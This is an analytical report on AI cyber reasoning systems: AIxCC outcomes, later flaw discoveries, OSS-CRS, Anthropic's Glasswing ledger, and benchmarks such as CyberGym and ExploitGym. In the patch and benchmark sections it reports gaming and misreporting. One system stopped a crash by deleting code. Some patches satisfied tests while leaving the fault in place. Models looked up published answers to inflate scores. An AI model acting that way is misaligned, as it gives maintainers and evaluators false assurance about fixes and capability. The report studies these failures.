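Across 11 agents, 83.1 percent of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3 percent passed every check. For Team Atlanta's component, the figures were 92.0 and 48.4 percent. Trail of Bits' component stopped one overflow in nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, by deleting all the code that extracted information about encrypted connections. The tasks were harder than average because the researchers had chosen flaws whose cause was outside the functions listed in the crash report.

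The method restores some of the CGC's automatic judging, but people still had to write and check 213 correct patches. The output comparison also covers only inputs that the fuzzers produced. The researchers reviewed Team Atlanta's accepted patches by hand and found that 6.8 percent left part of the cause in place.

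## Real flaws found and fixed during and after AIxCC

The AIxCC systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. Planted flaws needed no further work after scoring, but real ones still needed work from people outside the competition. Someone had to reproduce and report the crash, the project's maintainers had to confirm that it was a fault worth correcting, and someone had to add a fix to the project's code. Published totals often mix these stages, so a "found" flaw may be anything from a crash on a competitor's machine to a mistake that maintainers have already corrected.

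### Three counts from the final

DARPA counted 18 real flaws when it announced the results in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25, using the organizers' database. Woeste gives the highest count, 27, in *Hack to the Future*. Woeste works at the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which OpenSSF brought in to handle the reports to maintainers. OSTIF gave the list of possible flaws to Ada Logics, a company with long experience of fuzzing open-source software, and Ada Logics engineers reproduced all 27.

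| Source | Real flaws | What the number counts | Patched by the competing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 18 (6 in C, 12 in Java) | Flaws in the process of disclosure when the results came out | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 25 (10 in C, 15 in Java) | Distinct flaws, in ten projects | 12 |
| Woeste | 27 | Candidate flaws that outside engineers reproduced | Not given |

The total probably grew because DARPA announced its figure before anyone had finished sorting the crashes. The 27 is the best count of crashes that other people could reproduce, but not a count of vulnerabilities that maintainers confirmed. Woeste writes that some findings did not matter for security. For example, Apache POI's developers warn users to expect any type of exception when the library processes a document, so by their standards an exception is not a flaw. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the 27, but the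 affected project had not yet fixed it.

Some projects fixed flaws before the engineers reported them. Woeste thinks this happened because AIxCC teams had already given the projects their harnesses, and testing with those harnesses revealed the same flaws.

Woeste names six affected projects, while Zhang and colleagues name ten. The four that Woeste omits (POI, PDFBox, systemd and Wireshark) account for 15 of the 25 flaws in the longer list. Woeste may have named only the projects whose findings remained after the screening. If so, the number of flaws maintainers still needed to hear about was closer to ten than to 27.

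The types of flaw make this plausible. Most of the Java flaws are stack overflows or memory exhaustion, where an input makes the program call itself until it runs out of stack space or request more memory than the machine has. Either can crash a service, but neither normally lets an attacker take it over. Four of the ten C flaws are arithmetic overflows with undefined results, the same broad class as most of the zlib audit's findings. Only two are listed as buffer overflows, one in curl and one in Wireshark.

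Only two of the 25 real flaws came from the twelve tasks without planted flaws, one in a library for healthcare data and one in the monitoring program HertzBeat. Neither came from the five large code changes among those tasks. All three curl flaws came from the task in which the organizers had planted the format-string and leap-second flaws. Each may therefore have been an old mistake in curl that the task's code change exposed, or an accidental mistake in the code the organizers added. Two months after the results, Stenberg wrote in *AIxCC curl details* that he was still waiting for details of some of the teams' scans of curl.

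The competing systems patched 48 percent of the real flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list, compared with 68 percent of the planted ones. These percentages cover patches the systems produced, not fixes the projects adopted. Woeste says the engineers sent some of the patches to maintainers with the reports, but does not say how many the maintainers used.

### What the finalists found afterward

DARPA and its partner agency for health research, ARPA-H, had added $1.4 million in prizes for finalists who put their technology to use after the competition. CyberScoop described the money as a reward for showing that a system had been deployed in critical infrastructure. In practice, DARPA paid the teams to find and fix flaws in important software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA reviewed the teams' choice of projects and tracked how they dealt with the projects' maintainers.

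By the end of the paid search in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 open-source and commercial projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis. Cybersecurity Dive does not report how many of these flaws maintainers had confirmed or fixed. DARPA awarded $830,000, which works out to $10,000 per flaw. The article gives $10,000 as the maximum per project, but the limit may have applied to each flaw instead, since $830,000 would be hard to reach with 30-odd projects.

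Several teams have published their own totals, which overlap with the 83 to an unknown extent.

| Team | Found or reported | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta | 25 in 16 projects | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, 10 in other programs | Not given | Not given |
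| Trail of Bits | 2,036 in 70 codebases | Not given separately | 466 |

*All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain* gives the most detailed account, with figures up to February 2026. It uses the name FuzzingBrain for both the team's system and its later project. The team looked for widely used software with gaps in its existing fuzz testing, then had a language model write harnesses for the untested parts. In the final, the organizers had written the harnesses for the competitors. Fuzzing usually ran for more than 20 hours per target.

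A faulty harness can cause a crash, so before reporting one, the team checked that the harness's own logic was correct, that it called the library properly, that it entered the library where a real program would, and that it passed only data an attacker could plausibly control. FuzzingBrain reports a false-positive rate below 5 percent, though maintainers had not yet confirmed 19 of the 62 reports.

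One confirmed flaw was in simdutf, a library that converts text between encodings and is built into the JavaScript runtime Node.js. Certain text made one of its conversion functions read past the end of a buffer. The maintainers fixed it promptly. Another confirmed flaw was in curl, which could reuse a connection in a way that bypassed a login check. Finding this flaw would probably not have earned points in the final.

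The 62 flaws vary in severity. The team rated 22 of them high or critical. Six were in the printing system CUPS, but the names of two of those six suggest that they were in its fuzz tests, not in the printing software itself.

The maintainers of CUPS, simdutf and the Apache Avro data library fixed flaws within days, while those of BlueZ, the Linux Bluetooth project, had fixed none of the five reported to them. FuzzingBrain found that maintainers fixed flaws fastest when they received a clear report with a small input that reproduced the crash and a proposed patch. Bundles in the final rewarded a similar combination.

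Trail of Bits' much larger total of 2,036 bugs covers all of the company's open-source work, so it is not a count of bugs found by Buttercup, its AIxCC system. The company lists 1,357 of them as "reported + confirmed", 213 with a proposed fix awaiting acceptance, and 466 with a merged fix. These three figures add up to the total, so the 1,357 are the bugs that have no fix yet, whether or not a maintainer has confirmed them. The total also includes reports that maintainers closed.

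### Making the released systems usable

All seven finalists released their code, four of them on the day of the results. More than half a year later, the systems were still "largely unusable" by anyone except the teams that built them, according to Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *OSS-CRS*. Members of Team Atlanta co-wrote the paper, which examines every finalist's code.

The systems were built to run on the cloud that the competition had provided, which no longer existed. Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, and it requested more machines from Microsoft's Azure service as it ran. Every team had also written its own code for routine jobs, such as tracking spending on language models and rebuilding a program to test a patch, and would have to update that code as the cloud and model providers changed their services.

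The systems' parts were also hard to separate, so a researcher who wanted to combine Atlantis's fuzzer with Buttercup's patcher would have had to rebuild one inside the other. Still, "largely unusable" is slightly too harsh. Chin and colleagues note that three teams had released standalone versions by then and that Shellphish had published a guide to running its system locally.

Their answer was OSS-CRS, a common platform for running different teams' systems. A user supplies a project in the OSS-Fuzz format and a single configuration file that lists the systems to use and sets each one's share of the processors and memory and its spending limit for language models. OSS-CRS sets up each system's tools, compiles the project, and runs the systems side by side. The systems can exchange test inputs, proofs and patches, so one can repair a crash that another found. When a system proposes a patch,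 the platform applies it to a saved copy of the compiled project, rebuilds only what has changed, and reruns the crashing input and the project's tests.

More than 1,000 projects already use the OSS-Fuzz format, so OSS-CRS can work on them without special preparation. Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis onto OSS-CRS and ran it on eight of these projects, where it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. By Woeste's later count, Team Atlanta had used OSS-CRS to find the 25 flaws in the table above, in software including the PHP language and U-Boot, which boots embedded devices.

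OpenSSF took over hosting OSS-CRS in 2026 and placed it under its working group on AI and security (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). It also hosts FuzzingBrain and has accepted a third system. A special interest group on cyber reasoning systems brings the developers together to work out how projects can use these tools responsibly. OpenSSF also offers reviewers to check reports and patches before a maintainer sees them.

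The platform still suits a contest task better than some kinds of security research. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) for July include a presentation by someone who had run bug-finding campaigns with and without OSS-CRS. Researchers often look for one type of mistake across many projects, but OSS-CRS could not carry knowledge from one project to the next, resume an interrupted campaign or choose its own targets. AIxCC competitors did not need these abilities, because the organizers chose the projects and every task had a deadline.

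### Cost, permission and maintainers' time

In the final, each system could spend hundreds of dollars on a single task. Zhang and colleagues say that individual developers and small teams instead need a system that runs cheaply on one machine, and they suggest that future competitions include a track with tight resource limits. Chin and colleagues warn that without spending controls, a run can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

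The finalists nevertheless present their systems as a cheap alternative to the large AI companies' products. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a commercial model and get little useful information. He offered no test comparing the two, and the cost of either depends heavily on how much code it examines.

Companies that run critical infrastructure often faced bigger obstacles than money. Tyler Nighswander of Theori said some did not understand how the systems would fit into their operations, some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others were interested but could not get permission. Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" such organizations. It was also selling its system, now called Xint, to other businesses.

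The best example of success in infrastructure that Cybersecurity Dive gives is Trail of Bits' work with the US Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. The company says the work has led to many fixes, but it had to build an entirely new system because AIxCC had prepared competitors to analyze source code. Medical device software usually comes as compiled binaries, as the CGC's programs did. Other finalists had to adapt their systems to write reports for people, since the competition's scoring server had needed only structured data.

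Patch testing may be what infrastructure companies want most. Their equipment is often so customized that they struggle to test a vendor's fix before installing it. DARPA's Carney said that much of his conversations with these companies was about the systems' ability to check patches.

Maintainers' attention is the scarcest resource in open-source projects. False bug reports waste it, and so do valid ones that leave a maintainer to work out the fix alone. Chin and colleagues cite two cases from outside the competition. Curl ended its program of paying for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, and the maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, criticized Google for sending them valid bugs without patches.

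Woeste concludes from the POI reports that a system should read a project's documentation and check whether the maintainers would regard a crash as a security problem. The final's scoring did not reward systems for doing this.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

The same limits appear in a much larger effort unconnected to any contest. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source organizations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and records some of the results in a public ledger.

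In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity examined the ledger after nearly five months. He updated the figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the November number for reports still awaiting a fix.

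| Status | After nearly five months | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings, most of them not yet public | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

Between the two dates, the number of reports awaiting a fix more than doubled, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. The true number of fixes is almost certainly higher. Garrity noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes when the ledger showed 202, and that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's November analysis with the dashboard and concluded that some of the criticism came from misreading Anthropic's numbers. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft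 and Cisco find and fix in their own products. But even 421 fixes would have been less than a fifth of the roughly 2,300 flaws the ledger then listed as reported or fixed.

Most of the findings had not reached a maintainer. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the total at more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had been able to review about 6,000. Human review was therefore the first bottleneck, followed by repair. The delay also made some reports redundant, since projects had already fixed 18 of the flaws in the ledger by the time Anthropic reported them.

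If reports were sent faster, they would wait with the maintainers instead. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's new service, OSS Scanner, offers free scans to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck argues that the service shifts the work of checking onto maintainers, and reports that curl's developers decided 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

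Maintainers also rated the flaws as less serious than Claude did. Among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way, so a team could not rely on Claude's ratings to decide what to repair first.

Glasswing still shows that a general-purpose model can find many real flaws without a system built for a competition. VulnCheck traced 442 published CVE entries to Anthropic by November. The ledger doesn't show whether Mythos is better at finding flaws than the AIxCC systems, because they ran on different projects and the finalists used older models.

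The share of reports that led to a recorded fix was 58 percent for FuzzingBrain, 36 percent for Team Atlanta, 23 percent for Trail of Bits and about 4 percent for Glasswing. Apart from Team Atlanta, the efforts with more reports had lower shares. That pattern would fit a limit on how many reports maintainers can handle. The comparison is rough, though, because the four efforts define a report differently and had given maintainers different amounts of time.

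Automatic patches could ease this shortage if maintainers could trust them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models from 2026, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six serious and complicated real flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behavior. Few patches met this standard, even when the models could revise them after a validator's check. Many blocked only some routes to the flaw, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, so the failure rate would probably be much lower for simpler flaws such as a missing length check. But maintainers don't know in advance whether a patch is sound, so they still have to review each one.

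## CyberGym and other tests built from historical flaws

The CGC used planted flaws in invented programs, and the AIxCC final used mostly planted flaws in real ones, partly so that language models could not recall the answers. Many tests of AI systems instead use real code with real flaws that its maintainers have since fixed. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest such tests, collects 1,507 of these flaws from 188 open-source projects.

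### How a bug record becomes a task

OSS-Fuzz keeps most of what an automatic test needs. When it finds a crash, it saves the input, reports the flaw to the developers, and reruns the input on later versions until the crash is gone. It picks up changes once a day, so when a crash disappears, the fix must be among the last day's commits. Wang and colleagues bisected those commits to find the first one that stopped the crash. This gave them the code before and after the fix, the fix itself, and a working proof of vulnerability.

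GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then rewrote the developers' note on each fix as a short description of the flaw. The researchers dropped flaws whose notes were vague or covered several fixes, and checked that every saved input still worked. CyberGym uses each project as it stood just before the fix, whereas *Magma*, the earlier fuzzing benchmark, put old flaws back into newer code. Half of CyberGym's tasks use projects with more than 387,000 lines of code.

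An agent can receive four amounts of information:

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The flawed code |
| 1 (the main test) | The flawed code and the description |
| 2 | The same, plus the crash report from the saved input |
| 3 | The same, plus the fix and the repaired code |

The agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. In one task, it received a description with the name of a function that reads MNG images and the requirement that one block in the file be shorter than five bytes. The agent searched the source for the function, studied a sample MNG file and built a malformed one. Its first attempt caused no crash, so it added a zero byte, and the program read past the end of a buffer.

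To score an input, CyberGym runs it on the versions of the program before and after the fix, both compiled with sanitizers. The input succeeds only if it crashes the old version and not the new one. In AIxCC's delta scans, by contrast, the input had to crash only the code after the change.

The scores would mean much less without the run on the repaired version. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), the model crashed the program in 99.4 percent of tasks but triggered the intended flaw in 83.8 percent.

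### From 18 percent to saturation

Claude Sonnet 4 did best in the first full comparison of models, reproducing 17.9 percent of the flaws. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 reached 22.0 percent when set to reason at length and 7.7 percent when set to reason as little as possible. Tasks with long inputs were especially hard. Two of the models succeeded on only about 10 percent of tasks whose saved input was longer than 100 bytes, and such tasks made up two-thirds of the test.

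Scores rose quickly in 2026. GeekWire's *Microsoft's multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* reported 83.1 percent for Mythos Preview and 88.45 percent for MDASH, a Microsoft system that combines several models. By August the security company TrendAI led, and it reported a score about four points above Sangfor AI's 93.2 percent (TrendAI, 2026).

| Date | System | Intended flaws reproduced |
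|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| May 2026 | Microsoft MDASH | 88.45% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| August 2026 | TrendAI | About 97% |

Companies have not always reported the same measure. In July, Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (2026) announced a score of 96 percent for a newer version of MDASH. In August, Microsoft added a clarification defining a separate "any-crash" measure, and TrendAI's scoreboard listed MDASH at 91 percent. The 96 percent probably included crashes from flaws other than the intended one. If so, it should be compared with Mythos 5's 99.4 percent, although Microsoft had advertised a 12-point lead over Mythos.

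Small differences between top scores mean little. The security company depthfirst examined failed attempts and found that some resulted from faults in the test, such as a description that did not match the fix. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the company argues that the gap between scores of 90 and 95 percent may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security work.

A saturated test can also hide large differences in ability. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.1 percent on CyberGym, less than six points behind Mythos 5. But when Anthropic asked both models to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8 percent of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4 percent. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research organization Epoch AI, describes a similar problem, in which nearly saturated tests obscured how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at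 developing attacks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, drops CyberGym "due to saturation" and uses a newer test, ExploitGym, which has 869 real flaws, 186 of them in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to run unauthorized code that reads a secret. Attacks in the CGC final could score in a similar way, by reading a secret page of memory. Agents sometimes reach the secret through a different flaw, so a language model judges whether each attack used the intended one. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same model that had written the attack, which makes the result less independent than CyberGym's comparison of two program versions.

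*Cybench* (2024), whose tasks are much less realistic, had already become saturated in the same way. Its 40 exercises come from four capture-the-flag competitions and are divided into smaller steps so that testers can see how far an agent gets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best initial score without help on the steps, 17.5 percent, according to Yan in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. Mythos Preview later solved all 35 exercises that Anthropic gave it, hugobowne reports in *Section 3*. By June 2026 Anthropic had stopped running *Cybench* because it no longer showed improvements. CyberGym's real code made its tasks more relevant to security work, but it became saturated at least as fast.

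### New flaws found along the way

CyberGym also led to the discovery of new flaws, because old versions of real projects contain flaws nobody has listed. In the original experiments, 759 of the agents' inputs crashed a program after the fix. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest version, and Wang and colleagues traced them to nine previously unknown flaws. Those flaws had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days.

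The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the current code of 431 projects, with no descriptions. GPT-4.1 found seven unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, including four that both models found. With the earlier nine, the total was 34, of which maintainers had fixed ten when the researchers published these results. Wang and colleagues argue that CyberGym scores predict success on real work, since GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on both. The discoveries are real, but a comparison of two models is weak support for this claim.

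In 18 cases among the 759 crashes, the developers' fix was incomplete, so an agent could still trigger the right flaw by a route the fix had left open. The input would then crash both versions and wrongly count as a failure. The researchers replaced the "after" versions in these tasks with later ones that fully repaired the flaw.

### Answers in the training data

The records that make such a test easy to build are public, so a model's training data may include reports of the flaws. To check whether this affected results, Wang and colleagues compared each model's performance on flaws made public before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent, but there were only 142 newer flaws, so the drop could be due to chance. The researchers add that a published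 report seldom explains how to build the input that triggers the flaw, so remembering the report would not be enough.

These results rule out a large effect in those models but not a moderate one, and they don't show whether newer models have the effect. CyberGym's latest flaw became public in April 2025, and Mythos 5.1's knowledge cutoff is June 2026, so the benchmark has no flaws from after the cutoff for comparison. Researchers would have to keep adding recent flaws to make that comparison for new models.

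A model with internet access can get the answer without remembering it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that models looked up published solutions to public security exercises, which inflated their scores.

### Hints and the choice of flaws

In the main test, the agent also receives a description of the flaw. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9.4 percent of the flaws with a description and 3.5 percent without one. Providing a description is realistic for some work, since security teams often receive a written report with no working input, and Wang and colleagues cite a study in which experts needed about five hours to reproduce such a flaw. But it makes the score a poor estimate of how many unknown flaws a system would find.

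How CyberGym's flaws were selected creates a different bias. Fuzzers found all of them and sanitizers could detect them, and nearly all are memory errors in C or C++. CyberGym therefore leaves out flaws that cause no crash. It also has no Java tasks, though the AIxCC systems had their greatest advantage over an ordinary fuzzer in Java. TrendAI reports that about 30 percent of its proofs used no language model, which is plausible for flaws that conventional tools had already found. Not all of the flaws were easy, though, as Wang and colleagues cite a median of 324 days for fuzzers to expose flaws in OSS-Fuzz projects.

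Researchers can cover more kinds of flaw by preparing each task by hand. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses flaws for which companies or projects paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. Its tasks test discovery, attack and repair, and cover nine of the ten categories on a widely used list of web security risks. But the researchers had to write and check code to set up each system and judge the results, and the test includes only 40 flaws.

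### Adding repair

CyberGym's main score measures only whether an agent can trigger a crash. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from much of the same Berkeley group, adds repair in a test with 920 flaws in 139 projects. The agent receives the code and a working build, but no description of the flaw. It has to find a flaw, trigger it and write a patch that stops the crash without breaking the project's own tests.

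Those tests took a lot of work to prepare. The group used a coding agent to find and run the developers' tests for each project, and an expert then checked that they covered the code around the flaw. Of about 1,200 flaws that the group could reproduce, only 615 had tests that passed this review. The benchmark grew to 920 flaws as the group processed more records.

The agents had $10 and 90 minutes per task, except in the last row, where there was no spending limit.

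| Model | Repaired the known flaw when given a crashing input | Triggered any flaw without help | Triggered and repaired any flaw | Patch also stopped the known crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

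By these measures, agents therefore had more trouble finding flaws than repairing them. The last two columns differ so much because agents often found and repaired a different flaw from the one on record. Shi and colleagues count this as a success, which is fair to the agent. But if a project has many unlisted flaws, an agent can pass in several ways, and the score does not measure how many flaws it missed.

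The repair figures are probably too high. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of accepted patches only added a check at the point of the crash and left the underlying mistake in place. They still count these as successes and advise treating every patch as a candidate for review. Team Atlanta had found the same problem when it manually reviewed patches for the AIxCC flaws.

### A parallel from general programming

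Tests of ordinary programming have had the same trouble. SWE-bench gives an agent a real repository and a description of a problem, asks for a code change that solves it, and uses the project's tests to check the change. SWE-bench Verified, a selection of these tasks, became a standard measure of coding ability, but in February 2026 OpenAI said it had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

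The tests also accepted changes that maintainers would not want. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the passing changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The estimate allows for disagreement among maintainers. METR cautions that the result does not establish a fixed limit on the agents' abilities, because they could not revise their work after feedback as a human developer would.

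A good score on one realistic test may not carry over to another. When Wang and colleagues ran CyberGym on three models specially trained for SWE-bench tasks, none solved more than 2 percent. Both tests use real repositories, but writing a local code change for SWE-bench is a different skill from constructing an input for CyberGym that reaches a flaw deep inside a program.

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, instead measures success by whether a project's maintainer would merge the change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, graders combine hidden tests with a list of criteria written by maintainers, which covers correct behavior, code style and the project's conventions. DARPA had wanted this kind of measure for AIxCC but lacked one.

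The new criterion is harder to apply at scale. Maintainers have to write criteria for each task, and one of the two task sets in version 1.1 contains only 100 tasks. A person or an automated judge then has to decide whether a change meets those criteria, whereas CyberGym only runs two programs and checks which one crashes.

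## What the cases show about realism, transfer and scoring

To score security work automatically, organizers need a fixed way to feed input to a program and an effect that another program can detect. The CGC's organizers got both by replacing the operating system, while AIxCC's organizers used harnesses and sanitizers that developers already used, so they could leave more of the software as it was. Both groups also simplified their competitions for other reasons, such as fairness, safety and cost.

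### What stayed real

| Part of realism | Competition | What stayed real | What the organizers simplified | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | CGC | Intel processors; a host and network device shared by all of a team's services | Seven system calls; no files, threads or signals | Repeatable runs; tools could model the whole system |
| Platform | AIxCC final | Ordinary builds in OSS-Fuzz's format | One processor type; no Linux kernel | One set of programs could build and score every task |
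| Codebase | CGC | Unfamiliar programs without source code | Small, self-contained programs written to order | Thousands of functional tests for each program |
| Codebase | AIxCC final | Public projects of up to 4.9 million lines | C and Java only; supplied harnesses fixed the entry points | Fewer false crashes from misuse of a library |
| Flaws | CGC | Common programming mistakes, some based on famous cases | Planted flaws, each with a known attack and repair | A count of what the systems missed |
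| Flaws | AIxCC final | Unplanted flaws could also score | Mostly new planted flaws; every proof needed a detectable failure | Known answers that language models could not have memorized |
| Tools | CGC | A familiar instruction set | DARPA's own file format and test tools | Little use for outside knowledge; attacks with no outside target |
| Tools | AIxCC final | Developers' fuzzers and sanitizers; commercial language models | Restricted internet access | Less chance to look up answers |
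| Scoring pressure | CGC | Live opponents; penalties for downtime and slow patches | In the final, only rivals' attacks tested a patch's security | No need for expert judgment |
| Scoring pressure | AIxCC final | Penalties for wrong reports; human review of patches | Deadlines of hours; no penalty for slow patches | Points that a program could calculate from times and test results |

Most of AIxCC's reputation for realism comes from its codebases. In January 2024, Trail of Bits called the planned format a major step beyond the CGC because it would use real software and vulnerabilities, supply source code and cover many programming languages. The final covered only two languages, and most of the scored flaws were new. In an interview published by DARPA, program manager Andrew Carney said the organizers had made "synthetic forks", or altered copies, of real projects and inserted realistic vulnerabilities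 into them.

The CGC treated slow patches more realistically than AIxCC did. Trail of Bits warned that AIxCC teams could submit correct patches that were too slow to use, and asked DARPA to add a performance score, but DARPA did not include one in the final's scoring. Even the CGC's 5 percent limit, however, came from another contest. Price and colleagues cite the rules of Microsoft's BlueHat Prize, an earlier competition for security defenses, as their source for what industry required.

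### Whether real code caused better transfer

Kim and colleagues describe the CGC as a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture" and say that AIxCC emphasized practical impact. If AIxCC's results were useful because the competition used real code, future organizers should accept a lot of extra work to include it.

For flaws found during the event, the claim is almost true by definition. A CGC system could have had a perfect final without finding a flaw in any software that people used, while AIxCC systems searched such software from their first task. At least one of the flaws they found clearly mattered to developers, since DARPA reports that the maintainers of a C project independently found and fixed it during the competition.

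It is harder to say what caused transfer after the competition. The best evidence that using real code helped is how little work it took to adapt Atlantis, the winning system. Chin and colleagues adapted three of its flaw finders to their common platform. This took about one person-day for the Java finder, three for the multi-language finder and just over four for the C finder. They replaced the code that communicated with the competition's server and changed how the system built its targets, but barely changed the main analysis. The adapted system found its ten new bugs using half of a 32-core machine, with at most 24 hours and $50 of language-model use per project, so it did not need the competition's large budget. By contrast, Trail of Bits needed an engineer to adapt each new Linux program before Cyberdyne could test it.

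But much of this advantage came from OSS-Fuzz's format, which the organizers could have used for invented programs too. A system built for those programs could also have compiled and tested any real project in the same format. Realistic tools may therefore have contributed more to transfer than realistic codebases did.

Practice on real projects did not make the systems work everywhere. Chin and colleagues found that the systems' assumptions about installed tools and file locations often failed on projects outside the competition. The researchers left out Atlantis's symbolic-execution component, which had contributed only 1.7 percent of the system's results in the competition, because it was incompatible with some of these projects. Trail of Bits warns in its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* that the contest version of Buttercup "isn't terribly user friendly" because the company designed it for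 the competition's infrastructure.

Language models are a strong rival explanation. Zhang and colleagues note that three finalists built their flaw finders mostly from ordinary parallel fuzzing and language models, and that all three found several flaws the fuzzer alone had missed. Models have also found real flaws outside any competition, in CyberGym's projects and in Project Glasswing. A 2025 contest using only invented programs would probably have produced useful systems too, because its competitors would have had the same models.

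Access to source code also made the AI Cyber Challenge task easier, but CGC systems, which worked from machine code, were still useful on real software. In the Debian study that Brumley describes, Mayhem found new bugs in compiled programs for 28 cents each.

DARPA also paid for some of the transfer. AIxCC finalists found real flaws afterward, but DARPA partly funded their search. Unlike AIxCC, the CGC did not require teams to release their systems, although several published their tools anyway.

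AIxCC produced more public discoveries in its first year than CGC did, but it is too early to compare how many organizations still use each competition's systems after several years. Mayhem's large military contract came almost four years after the CGC final, and only 16 months have passed since the AIxCC results.

Some of what transferred from the CGC came from its ban on human help, which AIxCC also had, rather than from the realism of its programs. Because nobody could restart Mechanical Phish during the final, Shellphish divided it into small components that could move to another machine after a failure. In tests, the system kept attacking and patching with up to two-thirds of its computers down, according to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues. The team later reorganized its research lab's computers in the same way, which allowed much larger experiments.

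Real code therefore explains the discoveries made during AIxCC, and the shared format probably explains part of what followed. The comparison cannot show how much the code itself added. Scores on real code have not closely predicted later success either. The team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain finished fourth in the final but later reported 43 confirmed flaws, while the winner reported 17. The teams chose their own projects and may have spent very different amounts of time on them, so this is only weak evidence against the scoring.

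### Experiments that could separate the causes

An experiment could isolate the effect of real code by starting with two copies of the same system. One group of engineers would improve its copy using the CGC's challenge programs, ported to Linux and packaged for OSS-Fuzz, while another would use real projects. Both groups would have the same language models, budget and time. The researchers would then test both systems on real projects that neither group had seen.

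They would need to count the flaws that maintainers confirmed and the hours engineers spent getting each project to run. If real code mainly teaches systems to cope with difficult builds, the groups would differ most in engineering hours. If it also improves the search for flaws, the system trained on real projects would find more flaws even after both systems were running properly. They would need several pairs of groups, because in a single pair one group might have better engineers.

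The researchers could repeat the final test with language models switched off to see how much the result depended on them. They could also supply the same projects as compiled programs without source code. A sponsor could measure the effect of money by offering a randomly chosen half of the teams payments for later discoveries.

Nobody has run this experiment on the AIxCC systems. Zhang and colleagues decided that moving all seven to a common platform and measuring each technique would take too many resources for their study. Chin and colleagues designed OSS-CRS partly to make such comparisons possible, but they had adapted only one finalist's system when they published.

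### When to choose a closed arena

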